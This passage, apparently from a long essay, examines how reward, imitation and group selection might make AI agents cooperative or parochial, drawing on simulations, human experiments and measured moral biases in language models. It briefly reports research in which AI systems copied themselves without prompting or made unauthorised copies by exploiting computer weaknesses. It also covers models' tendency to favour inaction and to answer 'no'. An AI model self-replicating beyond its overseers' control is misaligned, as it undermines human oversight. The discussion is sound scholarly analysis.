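People, by contrast, cooperate in nearly half of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, although they too learn from rewards. The psychologist David Rand's social heuristics hypothesis offers an explanation that would apply equally well to machines. According to FORRT's *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, people acquire cooperative intuitions because cooperation usually benefits them in everyday life, and then apply them automatically. They may therefore bring habits formed among colleagues and neighbours to an unusual situation, such as a laboratory game with an anonymous stranger.

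An agent trained purely on its own payoff could cooperate in every one-shot game it plays, even if most of its games were one-shot. Suppose the agent cannot tell one-shot games from games of ten expected rounds, all its partners play tit-for-tat, and a share s of its games are one-shot. Tit-for-tat then earns an average of 3s + 30(1 − s) per game and constant defection earns 5s + 14(1 − s), so tit-for-tat is better as long as s is below 8/9. An observer who saw only the one-shot games could not distinguish the agent's cooperation from unconditional kindness.

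This objection weakens the prediction that agents will defect in one-shot games, but it also suggests a test. The agent must be trained on both one-shot and repeated games, with a reliable signal of which kind it is playing. If it still cooperates in one-shot games after long training, habit is a poor explanation. If it was trained only on repeated games, reward never corrected its behaviour in one-shot games, so what it does there depends on how it generalises.

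Evidence from people is divided. The hypothesis predicts that intuitive cooperation will decline as people learn that it earns them nothing in anonymous games, and *Longitudinal Evidence that Experience with Anonymous Interactions Reduces Intuitive Cooperation* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) found this decline. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) argue instead that intuitions are selfish and social heuristics weak. They attribute one-shot cooperation to strong reciprocity, a willingness to return cooperation even when no later benefit can follow. The objection about machines doesn't depend on who is right about people, since it requires only that an agent carry a learned habit into a situation it fails to distinguish from the one where it learned the habit.

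### When the reward includes someone else's payoff

The prediction also assumes that the agent is rewarded only for its own payoff, but designers can choose a different reward. Suppose the reward is the agent's payoff plus w times the partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. An agent whose reward weights its partner's payoff more than two-thirds as much as its own should therefore cooperate in a single anonymous round, whatever the partner does.

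Tennant and colleagues gave some learners rewards of this kind. Utilitarian learners received the sum of both players' payoffs (w = 1), and "kindness" learners received a fixed reward for cooperating. When either type made up half the population, overall cooperation reached about 70%.

A third type of learner received a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move. The researchers intended this as a norm of conditional cooperation, but these learners cooperated almost all the time and often picked aggressive partners, who exploited them. Their reward did not rise when they retaliated or fall when they lost points, so they had nothing to gain by withdrawing cooperation. To produce reciprocity, the reward has to make it worthwhile both to cooperate with cooperators and to stop cooperating with defectors.

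Duggins and colleagues rewarded some agents for the other player's coins as well as their own and penalised any gap between the two. These agents kept the coins on the last turn less often, by 34 percentage points in one design and 22 in the other. When a trustee who is ahead returns a coin, the trustee loses 1, the investor gains 1 and the gap narrows by 2. This raises the trustee's reward only if the weight on the investor's coins plus twice the weight on the gap is more than 1. Both weights ranged from 0 to 0.5, so many of these agents would still have earned more reward by keeping everything.

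The weight an agent puts on a partner's payoff can depend on the partner. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, by Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values its own payoff plus every other player's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player following the same rule. The probability starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each move it sees. If giving lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, giving to a stranger is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the agent gives. If the stranger turns out to be selfish and the probability drops below 1/3, the agent stops giving.

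Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let Bayesian Reciprocators compete with selfish and altruistic agents in a simulated population where agents with high payoffs were more likely to be copied. Selfish agents did best when pairs played fewer than three games together, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when pairs played three or more. Bayesian Reciprocators also spread when pairs met only once, if other agents often observed their actions. But if observers misperceived at least 7.5% of actions, selfish agents took over again. Concern for others survived under roughly the conditions where reciprocity gives agents higher payoffs, even though the Bayesian Reciprocator's rule doesn't include future rewards.

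The researchers describe the Bayesian Reciprocator as a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about those it recognises as its own type. It needs no group labels and does not sacrifice its own payoff to harm outsiders. It is also generous to strangers when it first meets them, which we would not expect of a learner trained only on its own payoff.

Generosity in a one-shot game doesn't rule out training on reward as its source. The agent could have learned the habit in repeated games, or the reward may have included the recipient's welfare. More training on clearly marked one-shot games, with the original reward, should distinguish these explanations. A habit should fade because it loses the agent points, but generosity should persist if the reward makes it worthwhile.

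## The case that selection among groups produces parochialism

A reward learner stops helping others if helping lowers its total reward over time. Selection can preserve such help if agents live in competing groups, because a group full of helpers may do well enough to make up for what each helper loses. Agents should then help only members of their own group, since helping a rival group strengthens the competition. Some versions of the argument also predict that agents will harm outsiders even when doing so leaves the agents themselves worse off.

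### Selection within groups and between them

George Price, an American theorist working in London, published an equation in 1970 that tracks how selection changes a trait, and two years later he extended it to groups. For groups of equal size whose members pass on their traits unchanged, it is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Let z be 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 for one without it. Then z̄ is the trait's frequency in the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change over one generation. An individual's number of offspring is w, and w̄ is the population average. Z and W are the averages of z and w within one group.

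A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low. Cov(W, Z) compares whole groups, so it is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring. Cov(w, z) compares members of the same group, and E averages the result over all groups.

Suppose the trait is altruism. Each altruist gives up c offspring and creates a benefit b that the whole group shares equally, so w = 1 − cz + bZ. Let G be the variance of Z between groups and M the average variance of z among members of a group. The first term is then (b − c)G and the second is −cM. Altruism spreads if their sum is positive, which simplifies to G/(G + M) > c/b. The left side is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Biologists recognise it as a measure of relatedness, since it reflects how much more likely two groupmates are to share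 the trait than two individuals drawn from the whole population.

For example, suppose one group has 80% altruists and another has 20%, with c = 0.1 and b = 0.5. G is then 0.09 and M is 0.16, so selection between groups contributes +0.036 and selection within them contributes −0.016. Dividing the total by the average number of offspring, 1.2, gives a rise in altruism from 50% to 51.7%. The share of altruists falls within both groups, from 80% to 78.8% in one and from 20% to 18.5% in the other. The overall share rises only because the more altruistic group grows faster. If individuals moved freely between the groups, their shares of altruists would soon become similar, G would shrink towards zero and altruism would decline.

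### Choi and Bowles's simulated foragers

Nothing in this calculation makes anyone hostile to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, added hostility as a second inherited trait. Their simulated population had 20 groups, each with 26 members of a single generation, and was meant to resemble human foragers before about 7,000 years ago.

Every member is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to create a public good worth 0.02, which the group shares equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001 from its own contribution. Tolerant members gain from peaceful dealings with other groups. Parochial members are hostile to other groups and forgo those gains. Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial members who are not altruists provoke conflict but won't risk their lives for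 the group.

Choi and Bowles list the steps of their model in a separate document, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist. In each generation, every group meets another. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the two groups' fractions of tolerant members. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability D, the difference between the groups' fractions of parochial altruists, because Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid fighting. The group with the larger fraction of parochial altruists wins a war with probability ½ + ½D, and otherwise the war is a draw.

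Suppose parochial altruists make up 0.6 of the first group and 0.3 of the second, and tolerant members make up 0.3 of the first and 0.6 of the second. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. If there is hostility, the chance of war is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If there is war, the first group's chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful dealings | 1 − 0.82 | 0.18 |
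| Hostility without war | 0.82 × 0.7 | 0.57 |
| The first group wins a war | 0.82 × 0.3 × 0.65 | 0.16 |
| A drawn war | 0.82 × 0.3 × 0.35 | 0.09 |

If there is peace, each tolerant member gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group. Each gains about 0.016 in the first group, which is more than a member loses by being an altruist, and 0.008 in the second.

In a war, each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. On average, the first group loses 2.2 of its 15.6 fighters and the second loses 1.1 of its 7.8. If the first group wins, each remaining member of the second group dies with probability 2.5D, here 0.75, which kills about 19 more. The winners' children then replace the dead.

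This one victory illustrates both terms of the Price equation. Because fighters die more often than their groupmates, their share falls from 60% to 56% among the winners and from 30% to 27% among the losers. But the winners and their children now hold about 46 of the 52 places. If children copied one parent's whole type, the share of parochial altruists across both groups would rise from 45% to about 53%. In a draw, the fighters die and their group gains no territory.

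After the wars, the groups play the public goods game, and members become parents with probability proportional to their payoffs. A child has two parents and inherits each trait from either with equal chance, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist can have children of all four types. Altruism and parochialism are therefore not automatically inherited together. Traits mutate at a small rate, and finally 25% of each group migrates at random. The program repeats this for 50,000 generations.

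Choi and Bowles's model makes it hard for altruism to spread. Group sizes are fixed, so a group with many altruists leaves no more offspring than any other unless it takes over another group's site. Without war, the between-group term is zero. Even if groups with more altruists could grow, half of the variation would have to lie between groups for altruism to spread, because an altruist gives up half of what its contribution is worth to the group. With random migration of 25% between groups of 26, a standard formula from population genetics puts that share at only about 5%.

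### Two stable regimes

The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two regimes. In the selfish and peaceful regime, altruism and parochialism each have a frequency of around 15%, parochial altruists make up 4% of the population on average, and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the altruistic and warlike regime, each trait has a frequency of around 85%, two-thirds of the population are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Switches between regimes are rare and abrupt. A change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

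The warlike regime persists even though only about 3.6% of the population dies in war in each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans from archaeology and ethnography. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are evenly matched and hostile meetings seldom lead to war. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population, because groups then differ most from one another.

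A parochial altruist would still leave more offspring by switching to another type, even though its group would then be more likely to lose a war. The type persists because most of the wars that parochial altruists win are against groups with fewer of them, so the land gained through their sacrifice goes mainly to the children of other parochial altruists. Peace similarly favours tolerant members, who gain most when both groups have many of them.

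Neither altruism nor parochialism survives alone. A population of tolerant altruists fights no wars, so its altruism goes unrewarded, while parochial non-altruists forgo the gains from peace without ever winning land. Larger groups and more migration make parochial altruists rarer, because both make the groups more alike. Parochial altruists become more common when the defeated suffer heavier losses. Plausible changes in the cost and benefit of altruism have little effect.

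However, one kind of parochialism is built into the model. Altruists contribute to a public good that only their own group can use, and no type can make a sacrifice to help an outsider. The simulation therefore explains how hostility to outsiders could evolve alongside sacrifice for the group, but not why an agent able to help anyone would choose to help only insiders.

### Favouritism without war

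In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a 50 by 50 grid whose edges join up, with at most one agent per cell. Each agent has a visible tag in one of four colours and two inherited rules, which determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. Ethnocentric agents help only their own colour, humanitarian agents help everyone, selfish agents help nobody, and traitorous agents help only other colours.

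The grid starts empty, and one immigrant with random traits arrives in each period. Every agent begins each period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Offspring go in an empty cell next to the parent, and each of their traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Each agent then has a 10% chance of dying. Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times, for 2,000 periods each. Over the last 100 periods, 76% of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected if selection had no effect.

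Since offspring settle next to their parents, a neighbour of the same colour is often a relative with the same rules. A helper loses a third of what the recipient gains, so by the condition derived above, helping spreads when relatedness between the two is more than one-third. Neighbours of the same colour can be that closely related, but neighbours of other colours usually can't, because they descend from different immigrants.

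Ethnocentric agents gain their advantage over humanitarians where two colours meet. A humanitarian whose only neighbour is an ethnocentric agent of another colour helps that neighbour and gets nothing back. The humanitarian's chance of reproducing falls to 11%, while its neighbour's rises to 15%. Ethnocentric agents therefore fill more of the empty cells along the border. Selfish agents can exploit ethnocentric neighbours of their own colour for a while, but their offspring settle around them and none of them helps the others.

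The colours do not create the cooperation, since *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups at all. It also finds that small changes in where offspring settle strongly affect how often ethnocentrism evolves, and that ethnocentrism depends on a high chance of interacting with close relatives rather than on local interaction as such. So the colours mostly redirect help that family ties would have supported anyway.

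These agents cannot harm one another, so the result shows that favouritism can evolve without war. It does not show whether hostility would evolve if agents could do harm. Clusters of different colours still compete for the same empty cells, although no cluster wins or loses as a unit. It is a separate possibility that labels or norms produce favouritism in groups that do not compete at all.

### What each kind of parochialism needs

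Help restricted to insiders can evolve only if a visible tag shows who is likely to share the helper's traits. Helping must also reduce the helper's own reproduction by little enough, given how closely the helper and recipient are related. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, that relatedness comes from local reproduction. If agents could copy the tag freely, it would soon stop being useful.

For hostility to evolve, harming outsiders must also lead to more offspring for the aggressor's group, as it does when winners settle on the losers' land, and the groups must stay different enough for this gain to outweigh the deaths of fighters. Choi and Bowles mention an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous. Each unit they paid cost the target three, so punishing an outsider left the punisher's group poorer but better off relative to the other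 group.

Whether that relative gain matters depends on the selection rule, which the experimenter chooses when the agents are artificial. Suppose one group has 50 points and its rival has 51, and a member of the first group gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's, leaving the scores at 49 and 48. If the experimenter copies only the higher-scoring group, the spite decides which group survives. If the experimenter copies every group with at least 45 points, both survive anyway and the spite only wastes a point. Selecting groups by rank is therefore much more likely to produce hostility than selecting them by a fixed standard, even when the agents and the game are identical.

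### Do altruism and hostility go together in people?

Rusch and colleagues trace to Darwin the idea that "in-group love" and "out-group hate" evolved together. Hannes Rusch's earlier review, *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), argues that the models' simplifying assumptions limit how much they can explain. It warns of two pitfalls in interpreting them: fighters may benefit directly from their group's victory, in which case fighting is partly self-interested, and members of a group may be close relatives, in which case the models describe help among kin.

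Choi and Bowles answer both objections. They accept that fighters gain something from winning, but calculate that the risk of death outweighs it by a wide margin. They also point out that their groups are fairly large and that mating and migration are random. The second answer is weaker, because after a heavy defeat, children of a single group occupy most of the losing group's site, and they are more closely related to one another than to the rest of the population. This is the variation between groups that the Price equation requires, and the calculation is the same whether the process is called group selection or kin selection.

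Such criticism has been effective. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now think it implausible that Choi and Bowles's model describes human genetic evolution. The model could still describe cultural evolution, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. Böhm and colleagues tested this possibility in five studies with 1,121 participants.

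Böhm and colleagues first had to measure altruism and parochialism separately. They measured altruism by asking participants to divide money between themselves and an insider, and parochialism by asking them to divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for themselves. Earlier researchers had compared how much people gave to insiders and to outsiders, which made completely selfish people appear unbiased because they gave nothing to either.

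In four of the five studies, more altruistic people were less parochial. The correlation between generosity to insiders and even-handedness towards outsiders was 0.54 among German students, and 0.43 when the students repeated the measures two weeks later. It was 0.46 among fans of two rival German football clubs and 0.54 among American Democrats and Republicans. Another sample of Americans chose between several pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. In this sample, the correlation was 0.50 for the pair each person saw as most in conflict and 0.62 for the pair they saw as least in conflict.

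The exception was a study of 111 Nyangatom, members of a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours. The two traits were uncorrelated (−0.01), and 100 of the 111 favoured their own people over a hostile neighbouring group.

Böhm and colleagues also sorted all their measurements into types. In 43% of measurements, people were generous and even-handed. In 29%, they were selfish but favoured insiders when their own money was not at stake, and in 14% they were generous and mildly parochial. The first two types correspond loosely to tolerant altruists and parochial non-altruists, which stay rare in both of Choi and Bowles's regimes. The match is loose because favouring an insider with someone else's money is far from being willing to fight, and because some people contributed several measurements. Even so, this is the opposite of what one would expect if altruism and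 parochialism usually occurred together.

Altruism and parochialism together do predict who joins in a conflict. The football fans could keep money or pay it into a pool that helped their own side and harmed the rival side. Each trait independently raised contributions, and the two traits, together with age and gender, explained 12% of the variation. The Democrats and Republicans could also pay into a pool that helped their own side and harmed nobody. People who were altruistic and even-handed gave more to this harmless pool, while contributions to the harmful pool again rose with both altruism and parochialism. But the two traits, together with age and gender, explained only 4% of the variation in harmful contributions.

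Böhm and colleagues found mixed support for the idea that conflict strengthens both altruism and parochialism. Nyangatom who lived near the border were more involved in recent fighting than those in the interior (54% against 16%). They were also more altruistic (d = 0.40), but no more parochial. Americans who judged several pairs of groups were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict between the groups (d = 0.14), but no more altruistic. Both comparisons were observational, so they can't establish that conflict caused the differences. The results do show that one person's parochialism can vary with the out-group. Choi and Bowles's model doesn't allow this, because its agents are simply parochial or tolerant.

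This evidence doesn't refute the simulation, which shows what selection would do under its rules and not what happened in human history.

### Does AI development involve Darwinian selection?

Competition between groups can shape artificial agents only if the agents are under selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will be. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) summarises his argument as relying on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits responsible. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three. In biology, altruism evolves towards relatives or towards partners who can return it, and Hendrycks doubts that either route will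 produce altruism in AIs that are far more capable than people.

The prediction is that AIs will be selfish towards humans, not that groups of AIs will favour their own members. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later work by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. One of the paper's examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

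The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They use an idea from another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, copies are accurate but imperfect, changes are small, and traits pass only from parents to offspring. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Most importantly, they can foresee some of the effects of a change before they make it.

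Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AIs to domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and they can select for docility as well as speed or strength. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless AIs, because customers and developers may prefer obedient ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive.

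*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher), makes nearly the same distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. The paper takes the second possibility more seriously than Boudry and Friederich do. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on abilities they acquire during use and improve themselves by design, which would make their evolution faster than biological evolution.

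In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry responds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry counts existing methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts or models as domestication, because people choose the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that control over AI reproduction is becoming less secure. They cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other research in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible.

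Second, breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. Breeders of complex systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and a limited set of tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Breeders may also change a trait unintentionally. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), selecting prompts for shorter answers also made the answers much less accurate.

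Pilgrim and colleagues list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, indicates that they share this worry but reject Hendrycks's explanation of it. If they are right, AI evolution could be dangerous even if AIs stay unselfish.

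Both sides agree that AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced outside human control. They disagree mainly about how close that is and how far breeders can be trusted. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose making the question measurable by assessing the whole system around a model for replication, heredity, variation and selection, and setting thresholds at which regulators should step in.

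Settling this dispute would not settle the prediction about parochialism. Lewontin's conditions can hold in a population with no groups, where the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. And when developers copy one another's techniques, the groups of AI systems become more alike, just as migration makes Choi and Bowles's groups of foragers more alike, so competition between groups has less variation to act on.

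Human control doesn't rule out parochialism either. People bred guard dogs to be gentle with the household and aggressive to strangers. If customers want an agent that puts their interests before everyone else's, a company could deliberately select for the same pattern, without any competition between groups of agents.

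## Do language models show human moral biases at human strength?

If imitation is the source of prosocial behaviour, a model trained on human text should show the same moral biases as people, at about the same strength. Reward and selection give less exact predictions. Favouritism towards one's own group is a poor first test, because competition between groups could also produce it. Omission bias and the identifiable victim effect are better tests, and researchers have now measured both in language models. They have also measured two less familiar tendencies, giving kinder survey answers than people do and rating victims as unusually moral.

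### Omission bias and the habit of answering no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. All are now well behind the best systems. Nine of the dilemmas involved a conflict between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 involved a conflict between the best overall outcome and a moral rule.

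The models gave more altruistic answers than people in the first set. In the second, they had a stronger omission bias and usually endorsed doing nothing. These two results are connected. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others. Equally strong biases towards helping and towards inaction would produce this pattern, because they would cancel out when helping required action and add up when it didn't. The models were more altruistic than people only when altruism meant carrying on as before, so their extra altruism may not carry over to economic games.

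Omission bias is easy to confuse with a habit of saying no when "no" means doing nothing, as in "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" Rewording the question as "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" separates the two, because doing nothing now means answering yes. A person who dislikes acting will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, while a model that favours the word "no" will answer no to both and contradict itself.

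In a second study, with 474people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording and found that most of the models had both biases. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 people and names GPT-4o as the one model without the "no" bias. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the bias towards "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

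A model that imitates people could have learned omission bias from them and then exaggerated it. The "no" bias is harder to explain this way, because people's answers show so little of it.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test made of 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's decision, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Two noes count as omission bias, because they mean doing nothing both times even though the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Two yeses count as action bias, and one of each counts as a consistent view about the deer.

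The eight main models answered "no" twice in 30% of pairs on average, from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. They answered "yes" twice in only 6% of pairs. Random answers would give 25% in both cases, so the 30% is weak evidence of a bias towards "no" by itself, and the gap between the two rates is better evidence.

These rates have no human benchmark, because Lee and colleagues did not test people. The rates also come from unusually hard scenarios. The researchers had a language model answer each scenario five times, each time from a different philosophical position, such as utilitarian or Kantian, and kept the scenarios where its answers conflicted. In a random sample of all the scenarios, the average rate was 17%.

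A bigger problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so the test cannot separate omission bias from a habit of saying no. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, in a supplementary set of five models. It was the only model without a "no" bias in the earlier experiment, and it showed no lean towards inaction here, answering no twice in 6% of pairs and yes twice in 9%. This is only one model, but it suggests that much of the apparent omission bias in other models could be a preference for the word "no".

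Larger models did better within each of the three families that Lee and colleagues compared. For example, the rate of double noes fell from 49% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 11% in the 70-billion version. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found a similar effect of size for a wider range of biases in 45 models, which gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Greater size reduced the bias by up to 39.5%, and more specific prompts reduced it by up to 14.9%. If larger models predict human text better, imitation should make them settle at the human rate. Nobody can tell whether 11% is close to that rate without human answers to the same scenarios.

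When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, double noes fell from 30% to 14% of pairs and double yeses rose from 6% to 14%. This removed the average lean towards inaction, but the models still contradicted themselves in more than a quarter of pairs. Making them give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised double noes to 40%. Lee and colleagues think models that commit to an answer early go on to rationalise it.

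### The identifiable victim effect

A model that copies what people write might show this effect clearly, while one that matches what they do should barely show it.

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers, with 51,955 valid trials. The first experiment adapted the original charity appeal. The prompt states that the model has earned five dollars and describes either Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, or food shortages affecting millions. The model then gives away between zero and five dollars. On average, the models gave $4.06 to Rokia and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a difference of d = 0.22. Raiyan compares this with the uncorrected meta-analytic figure for people, 0.10. The models' effect is many times larger than the figure corrected for publication bias.

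In dollars, however, the models' gap of $0.27 is much smaller than the $1.66 in the original human study. One model's answers to the same question vary much less than the answers of different people, so a trivial gap can produce a respectable d, as a selection of Raiyan's results shows:

| Model | To Rokia | To statistical victims | Gap | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
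| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave Rokia five cents less than the statistical victims, an effect size of −0.30, while the base version of Llama 3 gave her 86 cents more, an effect size of only 0.47. The dollar gaps are therefore a better guide to how much the description changed each model's giving. They still range from strong favouritism towards Rokia to a clear preference for the statistical victims. No single account of copying people would predict that range.

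Raiyan concludes that reasoning models reverse the effect, and cites GPT-5.2 as the extreme case. But the study's list of models classifies only DeepSeek R1 as a reasoning model. The best evidence is therefore the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. But prompting models to think step by step strengthened the effect, raising d from 0.15 to 0.41. Only an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar brought it down to about zero. Raiyan suggests that a model thinking freely about Rokia accumulates sympathetic reasons for giving, but did not analyse the reasoning to check.

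The models also differed from people in the published results in how they responded to a warning about the effect. The warning made people give less to the girl, Rokia. A similar warning didn't change what Raiyan's models gave to Rokia, but it reduced their gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents. Raiyan treats this as a version of the human result because generosity fell in both cases, but it fell for different victims.

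Earlier experiments found that describing victims individually raises people's gifts to one victim but not to a group of eight. The models gave more to described victims in both cases. With full descriptions, they gave $3.60 to one victim and $3.59 to eight.

### Kinder survey answers and more virtuous victims

A large comparison with ordinary survey answers gives a much milder picture. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 406 questions from three big social surveys and a study of risky choices. They described particular respondents in the prompt, including details such as age and income, asked models to answer as those people, and compared the answers with the respondents' real ones. The paper reports testing 18 models, although its main table lists 23.

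The score is the average weight of the model's answers minus the average weight of people's answers. Options are ranked from least to most benevolent, and option i of N has a weight of i/N. On a question with four options, each step is worth 0.25, so the overall average of 0.027 would correspond to about 11 in every 100 respondents choosing an option one step more benevolent.

The shift was larger for questions about avoiding harm (0.066) and presenting oneself well (0.059), and close to zero for emotional softness. On these questions, the models come close to human strength. The human benchmark also consists of self-reports, the kind of evidence an imitator of text should match best.

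However, the models were less able to imitate unkind people. Li and colleagues rewrote the personas of three models to be selfish and tolerant of harm. The models then gave less benevolent answers to questions about fairness and emotional softness, but their scores on prosociality, harm avoidance and self-presentation never fell below the average of the real respondents. A model that imitates people well should do better, since human writing contains many selfish characters.

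Sampling is unlikely to have caused the shift. When Li and colleagues varied the temperature, one model's average score moved by at most 0.01, and the scores of two others barely changed.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to see people as more moral after someone has wronged them. In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in the victim version the classmate breaks it. The student behaves the same in both versions, but people rate her moral character 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale in the victim version. All five models also rated her higher, by 0.5 (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash), averaging about 1.1.

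A second story involved a sexual assault. People rate the victim 0.9 points lower if she first agreed to intimacy and the man carried on after she wanted to stop than if she never consented. The models did not reproduce this penalty, but the evidence is weak because refusals left only two models, both versions of ChatGPT 5, with ratings for both victims. Both models gave each victim 9.0, the top of the scale. One also gave 9.0 to a woman whom nobody had assaulted, so its ratings were already too high to show any difference.

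Victim-blaming is common enough in human writing for a model to learn it, and developers have good reason to train it out. Liu did not test any base models, so this explanation is a guess.

The same study found that some biases were weaker in models than in people. In the human benchmark, a prestigious company has to pay three times as much compensation as an ordinary one for the same discrimination. Four of Liu's models awarded between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much, and only Gemini matched people. An expert witness's university also had less effect on the models than on people. By contrast, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that models are more biased than people when judging competence from faces. This held on nine-point scales as well as in forced choices, so the exaggeration can't be solely the result of forced choices turning a slight preference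 into a unanimous one. Models evidently exaggerate only some human biases, and a theory of copying would have to explain which ones.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

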